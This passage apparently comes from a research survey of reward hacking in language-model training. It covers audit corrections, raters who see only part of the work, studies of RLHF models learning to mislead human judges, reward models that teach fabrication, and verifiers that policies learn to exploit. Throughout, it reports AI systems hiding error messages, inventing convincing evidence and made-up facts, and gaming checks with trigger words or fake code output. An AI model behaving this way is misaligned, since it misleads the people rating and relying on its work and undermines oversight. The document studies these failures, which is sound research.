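The most doubtful premise is that nothing else is known about correctness. Anyone who knows what a Fibonacci number is can tell without an audit that the stored list is wrong. Moya and colleagues accept this. Their results rule out a guarantee that covers every possible labelling, and most labellings are absurd. A monitor may work well on a particular task if it uses knowledge that rules out the swapped labelling.

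Knowing a task's structure can be enough to design a check that catches shortcuts. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* describes a check that also poses each puzzle in a logically equivalent form. A real rule still works in the new version but a shortcut doesn't, and this check eliminated the shortcuts in controlled training.

Inspecting a small number of examples is another source of knowledge. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) looked for outputs that had reached the right answer through a leaked hint or a guess. For each output, they calculated the gradient that would make its reasoning more likely, compressed it into a short vector and sorted the vectors into two clusters. These steps use only the model and its outputs and, just as in the swapping argument, leave open which cluster contains the cheating. To identify that cluster,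 the researchers had strong language models, standing in for a human expert, inspect the 16 outputs nearest the centre of each cluster.

On logic puzzles and programming problems, the method had an F1 score of about 80%, compared with about 60% for the next-best method. F1 combines the share of flagged outputs that are cheating with the share of cheating outputs that are flagged. On mathematics problems, performance dropped when more than 90% of outputs were cheating, because the clustering tends to divide outputs into groups of similar size. The method is therefore best used early in training, while honest outputs are still common.

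A general idea of what cheating looks like can also help. The auditing agent in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) searches a run's outputs for suspicious patterns, then narrows down when each one first appeared. Its three successful cases mainly involved wording, structure or templates that left visible traces. According to the paper, subtler errors may need stronger outside evaluation or human auditors. The wrong year for the bridge is an extreme example of a subtle error, because it looks exactly like the right one.

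### How audits break the tie

If 20 accepted outputs could each be right or wrong, there are about a million ways to label them that fit the training record. Each accurate audit of an output halves that number by ruling out every labelling that conflicts with its result. For example, finding that the bridge did not open in 1889 rules out every labelling that marks that date as correct.

A language model can produce far more outputs than anyone can audit, so the trainer has to use audits of a few to change the rest. The simplest correction changes the parameters to make the errors found by audits less likely. This can also make correct outputs less likely, because they depend on many of the same parameters.

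Moya and colleagues' remedy is the projected audit correction, which removes the part of the correction that would change how fast acceptance grows. Accepted outputs consist of correct outputs and accepted errors, so if the correction has no immediate effect on their total probability, any probability it takes from accepted errors must go to correct outputs.

A model with two parameters shows the difference. Suppose the gradient of the probability of correct outputs is (0.5, −0.3) and that of accepted errors is (0.5, 0.3). The gradient of acceptance is their sum, (1, 0). Projection removes the first component of the error gradient and leaves (0, 0.3). With full auditing and a correction of strength λ = 10, the probabilities change at these rates:

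| Update | Correct outputs | Accepted errors | Total acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Reward and raw correction | −1.1 | −2.9 | −4.0 |
| Reward and projected correction | +1.4 | −0.4 | +1.0 |

The raw correction suppresses errors more strongly, but it also makes correct outputs less likely. The projected correction achieves selective control only if it is strong enough to overcome the push that the reward gives to errors. Write h for the gradient of the probability of accepted errors, h⊥ for what remains after projection, and ∇p for the gradient of acceptance. The condition is

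λ‖h⊥‖² > h · ∇p

In the example, this requires λ above 0.5/0.09, or about 5.6. A weaker correction can still raise correctness if it lowers the error share, even while errors become more common.

The condition applies to one moment, but Moya and colleagues also derive a bound on the error share over a period of training. In this bound, D is the most that the reward pushes up the log-odds of error at any time, and κ measures how effective the correction remains. The bound decays exponentially at the rate λκ towards D/(4λκ). With D = 0.4 and λκ = 2, for example, it approaches 5%.

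Both guarantees assume that the audits are accurate and cover every accepted error the policy produces. Partial auditing can also work if, after projection, the gradient of the audited errors points in roughly the same direction as the gradient of all errors. With random audits, inverse-propensity weighting gives an estimate of the full gradient that is correct on average, but the estimate from a single batch may still point in the wrong direction.

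### The language-model experiment

The digit-replacement experiment tested whether these predictions hold with sampled outputs and finite steps. Each prompt gave the policy, Qwen2-0.5B, six digits to convert and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair of digits. Copying the misleading hint produced an accepted error because the simple check covered only the last pair of the twelve-digit answer.

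Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on demonstrations, of which 30% were correct, 30% copied the hint and 40% failed the check. After this training, 69.5% of the model's outputs passed the check and 30.5% were correct. The model then went through 20 rounds of GRPO, producing eight outputs for each of two prompts per round. The table gives results on test prompts, averaged over five runs.

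| Training | Accepted outputs audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Raw correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Raw correction | Half | 97.2% | 1.9% |
| Projected correction | Half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Raw correction | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

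Without audits, the error share rose from 56.2% to 97.8%, and in every run reward went up as correctness went down. Both corrections reversed this in every run. With the projected correction, auditing a quarter of accepted outputs took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them.

The benefit of projection is less clear. The raw correction ended slightly ahead at every audit rate, though the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. Projection helped mainly early on, so a trainer with enough rounds could have skipped it. With full auditing, the projected correction reached 85.0% correct after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for the raw correction. By then, the raw correction had pushed acceptance below its starting level in four of the five runs.

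The task is probably a large part of why so few audits were needed. The demonstrations had taught the model one main way to cheat, copying hints, so penalising a few copied hints discouraged nearly all the other copying too. The penalties would generalise less if the errors were of many unrelated kinds. The audit labels were also exact, because a program could compute every right answer.

The auditing was also random, so any accepted output could be selected. In a version of the simulated problem with a small neural network, Moya and colleagues instead fixed the set of audited outputs in advance. When that set covered only a small fraction of the accepted errors, the final probability of error stayed high.

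## What raters who cannot check the facts teach a model

Many tasks lack the exact answer key that the digit-replacement experiment had. Raters, whether people or reward models, often judge work that they have only partly seen or cannot verify. Someone who asks an AI agent to research a purchase rarely reads the web pages it visited, and a rater with three minutes cannot read a long document. Their ratings depend on what seems likely to have happened, so training also rewards outputs that make the work look better than it was.

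### Judging by what probably happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what a policy learns from raters who see only part of each attempt at a task. Let s be everything that happened in an attempt, G(s) its true reward, and O(s) the part the rater sees, such as a log file. Different attempts can leave the same log. The rater therefore gives each possible attempt s′ a probability, B(s′ | O(s)), and judges by the average:

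G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

The sum runs over all possible attempts, and the result is the apparent reward. Raters compare attempts in pairs and, by assumption, tend to prefer the one with the higher apparent reward, more reliably when the difference is large. Given enough comparisons, a reward model trained in the usual way learns the apparent reward, up to a constant that does not affect which policy is best. Training then favours the policy with the highest average apparent reward, J_obs, instead of the one with the highest average true reward, J. Methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, have the same problem.

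The rater can err in either direction:

overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Let Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) be the averages of these errors over the attempts that policy π makes. Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing π with a reference policy, which in their main result is the best policy under the true reward:

- Deceptive inflation: Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). The rater overestimates the policy by more, and the policy looks better overall.
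- Overjustification: Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). The rater underestimates the policy by less, but the policy earns less true reward.

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Overjustification counts as a fault even though it gives the rater a more accurate picture. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail, which leaves the supervisor better informed but leaves no time to plan the next steps.

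Their main theorem compares two policies, one optimal only under the true reward and the other optimal only under the apparent reward. If what happened fully determines what the rater sees, the second policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the first.

The reason is that, for any policy,

J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

Moving from the truly optimal policy to the apparently optimal one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left-hand side grows. The right-hand side must grow too, so Ē⁺ rises or Ē⁻ falls. A rise in Ē⁺ is deceptive inflation, because J_obs has also risen, and a fall in Ē⁻ is overjustification, because J has also fallen.

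### An agent that hides error messages

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the agent's score, installing CUDA adds another 10, and a failed attempt to install CUDA subtracts 5. The agent can also set its command to discard error messages, which would hide a failure. Suppose a hidden failure subtracts 6, because the user dislikes the concealment as well as the failure.

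If the drivers appear in the log but CUDA does not, either the agent stopped after the drivers or CUDA failed and the agent hid the errors. Suppose the rater considers these explanations equally likely and a CUDA installation succeeds half the time. This log then has an apparent reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, compared with −4 for a failure that appears in the log.

| After installing the drivers | Average true reward | Average apparent reward | Overestimation | Underestimation |
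|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Training on these ratings selects the policy that hides errors, which is called deceptive inflation. The rater already suspects that half of all silent logs conceal a failure, but training would select honest logging only if the rater were more than five-sixths sure that a silent log conceals one.

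A more suspicious rater can cause the opposite fault, called overjustification. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers and earn a reward of 1. If the rater is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure, stopping has an apparent reward of −4.4, while attempting the installation with full logging has a true and apparent reward of −2.5. Training therefore selects the attempt, even though it will probably fail, because the full log leaves the rater in no doubt about what happened.

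Raters' trust can mislead training too. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent asks for a detailed report, which the user doesn't want to read. If raters are 90% sure that no trace means success, the agent learns to skip the installation. If they are only 10% sure, it learns to produce the unwanted report.

These faults would disappear if raters knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly about it, because their average judgement would then be right even if they saw nothing. But training keeps changing the policy, so raters who have learned that silent logs are usually harmless will go on trusting them while the policy learns to hide errors.

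Another remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what raters believe, so that it can work back from their judgements to the true reward. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater in four versions of the two examples. Ordinary training missed the best policy in all four, and the corrected version found it in three, one of them by luck. The correction failed in the case shown in the table because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the algorithm cannot learn from any number of ratings how much the user values each of those outcomes separately. The correction also requires a full description of the rater's beliefs, which nobody has for real people.

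### People judging under time limits

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the concern on human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their 7-billion-parameter models are weak by today's standards, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Human ratings were too expensive to use during training, so the researchers scored the arguments with a reward model trained either on judgements of similar arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. A pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests, so the reward for a program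 was 1 if it passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The last column of the table covers only cases where the model was wrong both before and after training.

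| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. Wen and colleagues found that the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued consistently for wrong answers, whereas the original models sometimes contradicted themselves. The trained models' wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on tests instead of reading the code. One such program passed every test a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full suite. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the suite but failed the rater's first test. Raters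 spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they were not putting in less effort.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that major bugs may explain much of this result. They inspected the code and found that the reward models for the question task were never given the passage, so their scores could not reflect which answer was right. The policy was given only the beginning of the passage. When they checked the shortened passages with GPT-4o, it classified 86% to 88% as lacking enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original set-up, the policy ended up answering with the same letter about 98% of the time.

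The critics then repeated the experiment with the general reward model and a newer policy that could read longer texts. They gave both models the full passage and added instructions to reason before answering. As the reward rose, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text alone does not explain the original pattern.

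Chandna and colleagues had enough computing budget to correct only one of the three settings, and they did not repeat the study with human raters. The programming result has a milder version of the same flaw, since about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, because human judges work with limited information too, but the published paper did not mention it.

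The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say that this has already happened in systems trained on user feedback. They dispute that Wen and colleagues observed it under ordinary training conditions. The question task is better understood as a test of what happens when neither the policy nor the reward model can find the right answer, which leaves almost nothing to reward except persuasive argument. When both had access to the facts, correct answers were rewarded more than persuasive ones.

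### Two reward models with different blind spots

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, a more recent paper, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) compare what different reward models teach when none of them can verify facts. They borrow the term "rent" from economics for reward that true quality does not justify. They trained Qwen and Llama policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters against small reward models from the same two families. They used the average score of two larger reward models as a proxy for true quality. Judges from an unrelated model family agreed with that score on about 86% of comparisons.

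The small reward models learned from comparisons in one shared pool, for which the larger models had chosen the preferred responses. The researchers gave the Qwen reward model less data to lower its accuracy to the Llama reward model's. In the main experiment, both picked the better of two responses 79.8% of the time. The researchers trained each combination of policy and reward model for 600 steps in three separate runs.

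To measure how much of the gain was real, Wang and colleagues expressed both scores in standard deviations and calculated

unbacked share = 1 − (rise in quality) / (rise in reward)

If the reward rises by 2 and quality by 1.2, for example, the unbacked share is 40%. By the end of training, the share was between 41% and 66%. Most of the improvement in quality came early. In one run, the unbacked share rose from 7% after 50 steps to 39% after 600, because quality levelled off while the reward kept rising. Quality never fell more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak, so most of the unbacked reward came without a matching loss of quality on typical prompts.

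Typical prompts rarely test whether a model makes things up, so the researchers also asked 300 ordinary factual questions and 300 about things that don't exist, such as the provisions of the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". A model that answers the second kind honestly says that it cannot verify the item.

| Policy | Reward model | Unbacked share | Factual questions: correct | Factual questions: unanswered | Nonexistent items: details invented |
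|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Before training | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, and policies trained on it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent, and policies trained on it left 67% to 98% of factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. The two reward models had the same overall accuracy but taught opposite faults, and training against either one reduced the number of correct answers.

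The policies already invented details in 83% and 95% of cases before reinforcement learning, so training with the Qwen reward model mostly reinforced an existing tendency. Training with the Llama reward model had a larger effect. It sharply reduced fabrication but left one policy answering almost no factual questions, a loss that barely showed in average quality on typical prompts.

Wang and colleagues conclude that policies learn the behaviours their reward model scores higher. Before training, the Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty, while the larger models scored them 0.80 to 1.12 below. The Llama reward model fits this conclusion less well. It gave no extra score to the Qwen policy's inventions but gave an extra 0.56 to the Llama policy's, and that policy still learned to invent less. The extra score for one behaviour is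 therefore an unreliable guide to what a policy will learn if another response to the same prompt, such as advice on where to look, scores higher still.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, developed differently. The researchers added a hint such as "I think the answer is [incorrect], but I'm really not sure" to factual questions. Before training, the hint raised the share of wrong answers by 57 percentage points for the Qwen policy and 64 for the Llama policy, counting only responses that chose either the right answer or the suggested one. The larger models scored answers that followed the hint 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower than other answers, while the small reward models scored both about the same.

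The small reward models thus neither penalised nor favoured sycophancy, and after training the effect of the hint was within 9 points of its starting value in every combination. For the Llama policy with the Llama reward model, this figure is very uncertain because so few responses gave an answer. Undetected faults persisted, but they spread only when they earned a higher score. This pattern appeared in a few small models and is not a general rule, because Moya and colleagues' analysis shows that accepted errors can outgrow correct outputs even when both earn the same reward.

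Much of the unbacked reward had less to do with facts. Formatting accounted for 35% of it when the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen reward model, but at most 4% under the Llama reward model. Larger models show some sign of the same tendency. In three public model series with 7 to 8 billion parameters, formatting became more common during training on preferences, then stayed level during training with automatic tests.

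Better reward models reduced the problem. In a separate test without reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues drew 64 responses per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. The unbacked share averaged 42% with reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. They also tested audits during training. All of these results depend on treating two larger reward models as the truth, and those models may also misjudge some responses.

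### Why effort moves to what is measured

Economists have a standard explanation for this pattern. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that an employee with several tasks will shift effort from the ones that are hard to measure to the ones that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI training.

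An output has N qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and good formatting, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The policy divides a fixed budget of effort between the qualities. Effort eᵢ produces an amount gᵢ(eᵢ) of quality i, with diminishing returns. The developer values quality i at wᵢ per unit, and the evaluation rewards each measured quality at rᵢ per unit. Wang and Huang assume that the policy behaves as if it were maximising the sum of vᵢ × gᵢ(eᵢ), where

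vᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for measured qualities

vᵢ = (1 − λ)wᵢ for unmeasured qualities

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the evaluation drives behaviour. The remaining weight, 1 − λ, measures how far the policy has come to act on the developer's real priorities.

Suppose that confident detail and accuracy matter equally, but the evaluation measures only detail and rewards it at its true value. Suppose also that spending effort e on either quality produces √e units of it. With 100 units of effort, the best split is 50 units on each.

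| λ | Effort on detail | Effort on accuracy | Measured quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

As λ rises from 0 to 0.9, the measured score improves by 41% but the total value falls by 23%. Wang and Huang prove that this happens in general. Every unmeasured quality keeps only the fraction 1 − λ of its true weight, and every measured quality keeps more. An unmeasured quality therefore never gets more effort than it should, and the total value always falls short of the best possible.

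Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is inevitable under any evaluation that leaves something out, whatever the training method. But their proof only compares the policy with an ideal allocation of the same effort, so it doesn't show that training makes a model worse than it was before. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, quality rose for much of the training even though the reward models could not verify facts. Wang and Huang also accept that the distortion shrinks when qualities go together, for instance when careful reasoning makes an answer both clearer and more accurate.

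Whether a fault grows in training depends as much on how the reward model weights different qualities as on which qualities it covers. Wang and Huang use sycophancy to illustrate their theory. If raters can't tell a pleasing wrong answer from an unwelcome right one, they argue, the reward model will give user satisfaction too much weight, and training will push the policy toward pleasing users. But the small reward models in the Qwen and Llama experiment gave agreement no extra weight, and sycophancy did not increase, so knowing that raters can't see a fault is not enough to predict that it will grow.

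Wang and Huang expect the problem to worsen as agents gain more tools, because evaluators also need to check how tools work together. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. If a fixed share of pairs needs separate checks and spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs, coverage tends towards zero. The damage depends on how much the unchecked combinations matter, which can't be determined from the number of pairs.

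### How far a policy resembles an employee

The comparison with an employee works because it requires only behaviour that looks like the pursuit of a weighted sum, whatever the motives behind it. Training can produce such behaviour by reinforcing whatever scores well. The remedies are similar too. An employer can measure more of the work or make less of the pay depend on the measure. In training, a penalty for drifting from the original policy has roughly the second effect. Wang and colleagues credit this penalty with keeping quality from falling, and in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, quality fell further from its peak.

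However, a policy learns only from the outputs it produces, whereas an employee can read the terms of a bonus and change how they work the same day. Training can't reward a trick that would earn full marks until the policy happens to produce it, so training first reinforces what the policy already does often, as it did with fabrication.

An employee who neglects accuracy could usually have been accurate with more effort, but a model with a billion parameters may lack the information needed to answer, and shifting effort toward accuracy won't supply it. The rater then needs to reward the response "I don't know", but a rater who cannot check the facts has trouble telling when that response is appropriate.

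The assumption of a fixed budget of effort is also questionable. When the Qwen policy was trained against the Llama reward model, its average response grew from 218 to 847 tokens. It could add text that looked diligent without cutting anything else, at least until it reached the length limit.

Employees may also go back to careful work once nobody is counting their output, but the policies still behaved as training had shaped them in the fabrication and sycophancy tests, which took place after training with no reward at stake.

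A trainer can examine a reward model directly, which is an advantage over employers, who can seldom tell exactly what their staff think will be rewarded. Wang and Huang suggest that, before releasing the policy, developers calculate how the reward model's score changes with each quality of a response and compare the result with what they value. Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of formatting on the score more simply, by removing it from finished responses and scoring them again.

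## Random and systematic errors in a cheap check

Trainers can sometimes do without a strong check, because one that makes mistakes may still improve the policy. Some researchers conclude that wrong rewards only slow training down. Others report policies that stopped improving, or lost nearly all their skill, under checks that looked fairly accurate at the start. Whether the policy can learn to trigger the check's errors explains much of this disagreement.

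### Two error rates and their difference

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the chance that a check accepts a correct output, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the chance that it rejects one, so the two add up to 1. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the chance that the check accepts a wrong output. A false positive is therefore the same thing as an accepted error. The difference

J = TPR − FPR

is known as Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect check, 0 for a check that accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often, and negative for a check that prefers wrong ones.

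J differs from the share of verdicts that are right. If 5% of a policy's outputs are correct, a check that rejects everything is right 95% of the time, but its J is 0 and the policy learns nothing from it.

Error rates vary widely between checks. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi list an FNR of 10.4% and no false positives for a rule-based checker, and an FNR of 16.2% and an FPR of 33.6% for a language model judge. J is therefore about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the judge. Rule-based checkers do worse when answers are harder to compare, and accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions.

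Program tests can reject correct solutions and accept wrong ones. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from real software projects in which tests decide whether a model's change is right. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least about 16% of the whole benchmark. Neither percentage is an FNR, because a flawed test may still accept many correct solutions. The benchmark's tests also accept wrong solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automated attacker found a known-incorrect change that passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks sampled.

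### Why J decides the direction of learning

Suppose the check's errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is correct and not on anything else about it. Let m be the probability that the policy's output to a given prompt is correct. A correct output earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so the mean reward is

m × TPR + (1 − m) × FPR

Subtracting this from each gives the average advantages:

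correct outputs: (1 − m) × J

wrong outputs: −m × J

Training makes correct outputs more likely if J is positive and wrong outputs more likely if J is negative. The table shows one case of each, for a policy that is right half the time.

| | Useful check | Harmful check |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| FPR | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| J | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Mean reward | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Average advantage, correct outputs | +0.30 | −0.05 |
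| Average advantage, wrong outputs | −0.30 | +0.05 |

The useful check works even when most of the outputs it rewards are wrong. If only 5% of outputs are correct, accepted errors outnumber accepted correct outputs by more than six to one. But the check rejects 70% of wrong outputs, and because its errors are random, the wrong outputs it rejects look just like the wrong outputs it accepts, so the penalties on the rejected ones outweigh the rewards to the accepted ones. In Moya and colleagues' analysis, accepted errors could outgrow correct outputs because they could differ systematically from the outputs that the check rejected.

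GRPO compares outputs for the same prompt with each other, so J has to be positive on each kind of prompt. A check with a J of 0.8 on 90% of prompts and −0.2 on the other 10% has an average J of 0.7, but it still pushes the policy towards wrong answers on that 10%.

### Rate or fate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether random errors change only the speed of learning or also where it ends. They treat GRPO as a smooth process with very small steps. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct output and one kind of wrong output, the probability of a correct output changes at the rate

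η × (J / σ) × [m(1 − m)]²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Any positive J, however small, therefore takes the policy to m = 1, as long as the policy sometimes produces a correct output at the start. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise affects how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. They estimate that a check with a J of 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one.

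The delay can be longer late in training. With a perfect check, the share of wrong outputs eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps. If the check randomly rejects some correct outputs, the share shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. Halving it then requires doubling the total number of steps, instead of multiplying that number by about 1.4.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped test results. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, and they repeated every setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

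| FPR | FNR | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicts. A J of only −0.1 destroyed nearly all of the model's ability, although the limit on output length may have contributed. Failing models tend to write longer outputs, and the training software gave a reward of zero to any output over the limit, which can lower J further.

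The claim about where learning ends is still a prediction, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether those runs would have caught up.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a trainer knows how often the check errs, it seems natural to adjust the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. Their backward correction requires both error rates and replaces the reward with

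(reward − FPR) / J

For the useful check above, an accepted output now gets a reward of (1 − 0.3)/0.6, or about 1.17, and a rejected one gets −0.5. A correct output averages 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0, which are the true rewards. However, dividing by a small J makes individual rewards large and noisy.

The forward correction requires only the FNR. It gives accepted outputs a weight equal to the FNR and rejected outputs a weight of FNR − 1. With an FNR of 0.1, these weights are +0.1 and −0.9. The average weight is then zero for correct outputs and −0.6, or −J, for wrong ones. Training lowers the probability of wrong outputs, which raises the probability of correct ones because the total is fixed. The average update points in the same direction as under the true reward but is only J times as large.

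To estimate the false negative rate (FNR) of a rule-based checker, Cai and colleagues use TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to recheck a random 10% of the outputs the checker rejects. Suppose the checker accepts 400 outputs and rejects 624, and TinyV overturns 10 of the roughly 62 rejections it rechecks. Dividing 10 by the 10% recheck rate gives an estimated 100 false negatives, so the estimated FNR is 100/(100 + 400), or 20%. The method assumes that TinyV is right and that the checker accepts no wrong answers.

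Random errors with a positive J already leave the average direction of learning correct, so neither correction changes it. The backward correction makes the average update larger, while the forward correction only subtracts a constant from the reward, which doesn't affect the average update. Cai and colleagues point out that ordinary GRPO would cancel both corrections, because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which turns rewards of 1.17 and −0.5 into the same advantages as 1 and 0. They therefore leave out this standardisation when they apply the corrections, so part of any improvement may come from that change.

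The improvements were modest with real checkers. For four policies with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, rechecks combined with the forward correction beat the rule-based checker alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. For all four policies, using a language model as the only judge was 1.2 to 11.5 points worse than using the rules.

In a test with artificial errors, Cai and colleagues set the FPR to 20% and the FNR to 5% for some prompt and answer formats and 45% for others. J was positive in every case, but uncorrected training lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the two corrections raised accuracy to 31.2% and 31.9%. A positive J should have led to slow improvement even without correction, so either the dependence on format or the details of the training method must have mattered a great deal. Cai and colleagues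 show that a bias remains when errors depend on an answer's content, and that its size depends on how closely the errors correlate with features that training can make more or less common.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the prompt or output. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a program can compute every correct answer. They then built errors into the check used in training. Each run lasted 500 steps. The table gives accuracy on new problems.

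| Error in the check | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
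| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the policies learned to avoid the formatting that got answers rejected. In a more extreme test, the check rejected every answer in English. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3 learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words, and both went on to improve at arithmetic. But the policy needs some way to avoid the error. If a check rejected every answer to one type of question, the policy could learn nothing from those questions.

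Systematic false positives were much more damaging. Under the "Certainly" rule, the policies began their answers with that word and otherwise reasoned mostly as before. Once nearly every output earned the full reward, the policies could learn nothing more from it. Under the "python" rule, they wrote code-like text and then made up the result of running it.

The "python" runs also show when J is unreliable. The check never rejected a correct answer, so its TPR was always 1 and its J could not be negative. By the rule for random errors, accuracy should never have fallen. But these errors all favoured one style of output. Suppose ordinary reasoning gets the sum right 40% of the time and the made-up code gets it right 2% of the time. The flawed check gives ordinary reasoning an average reward of 0.4 and the made-up code a reward of 1, so the policy shifts to the made-up code and becomes less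 accurate.

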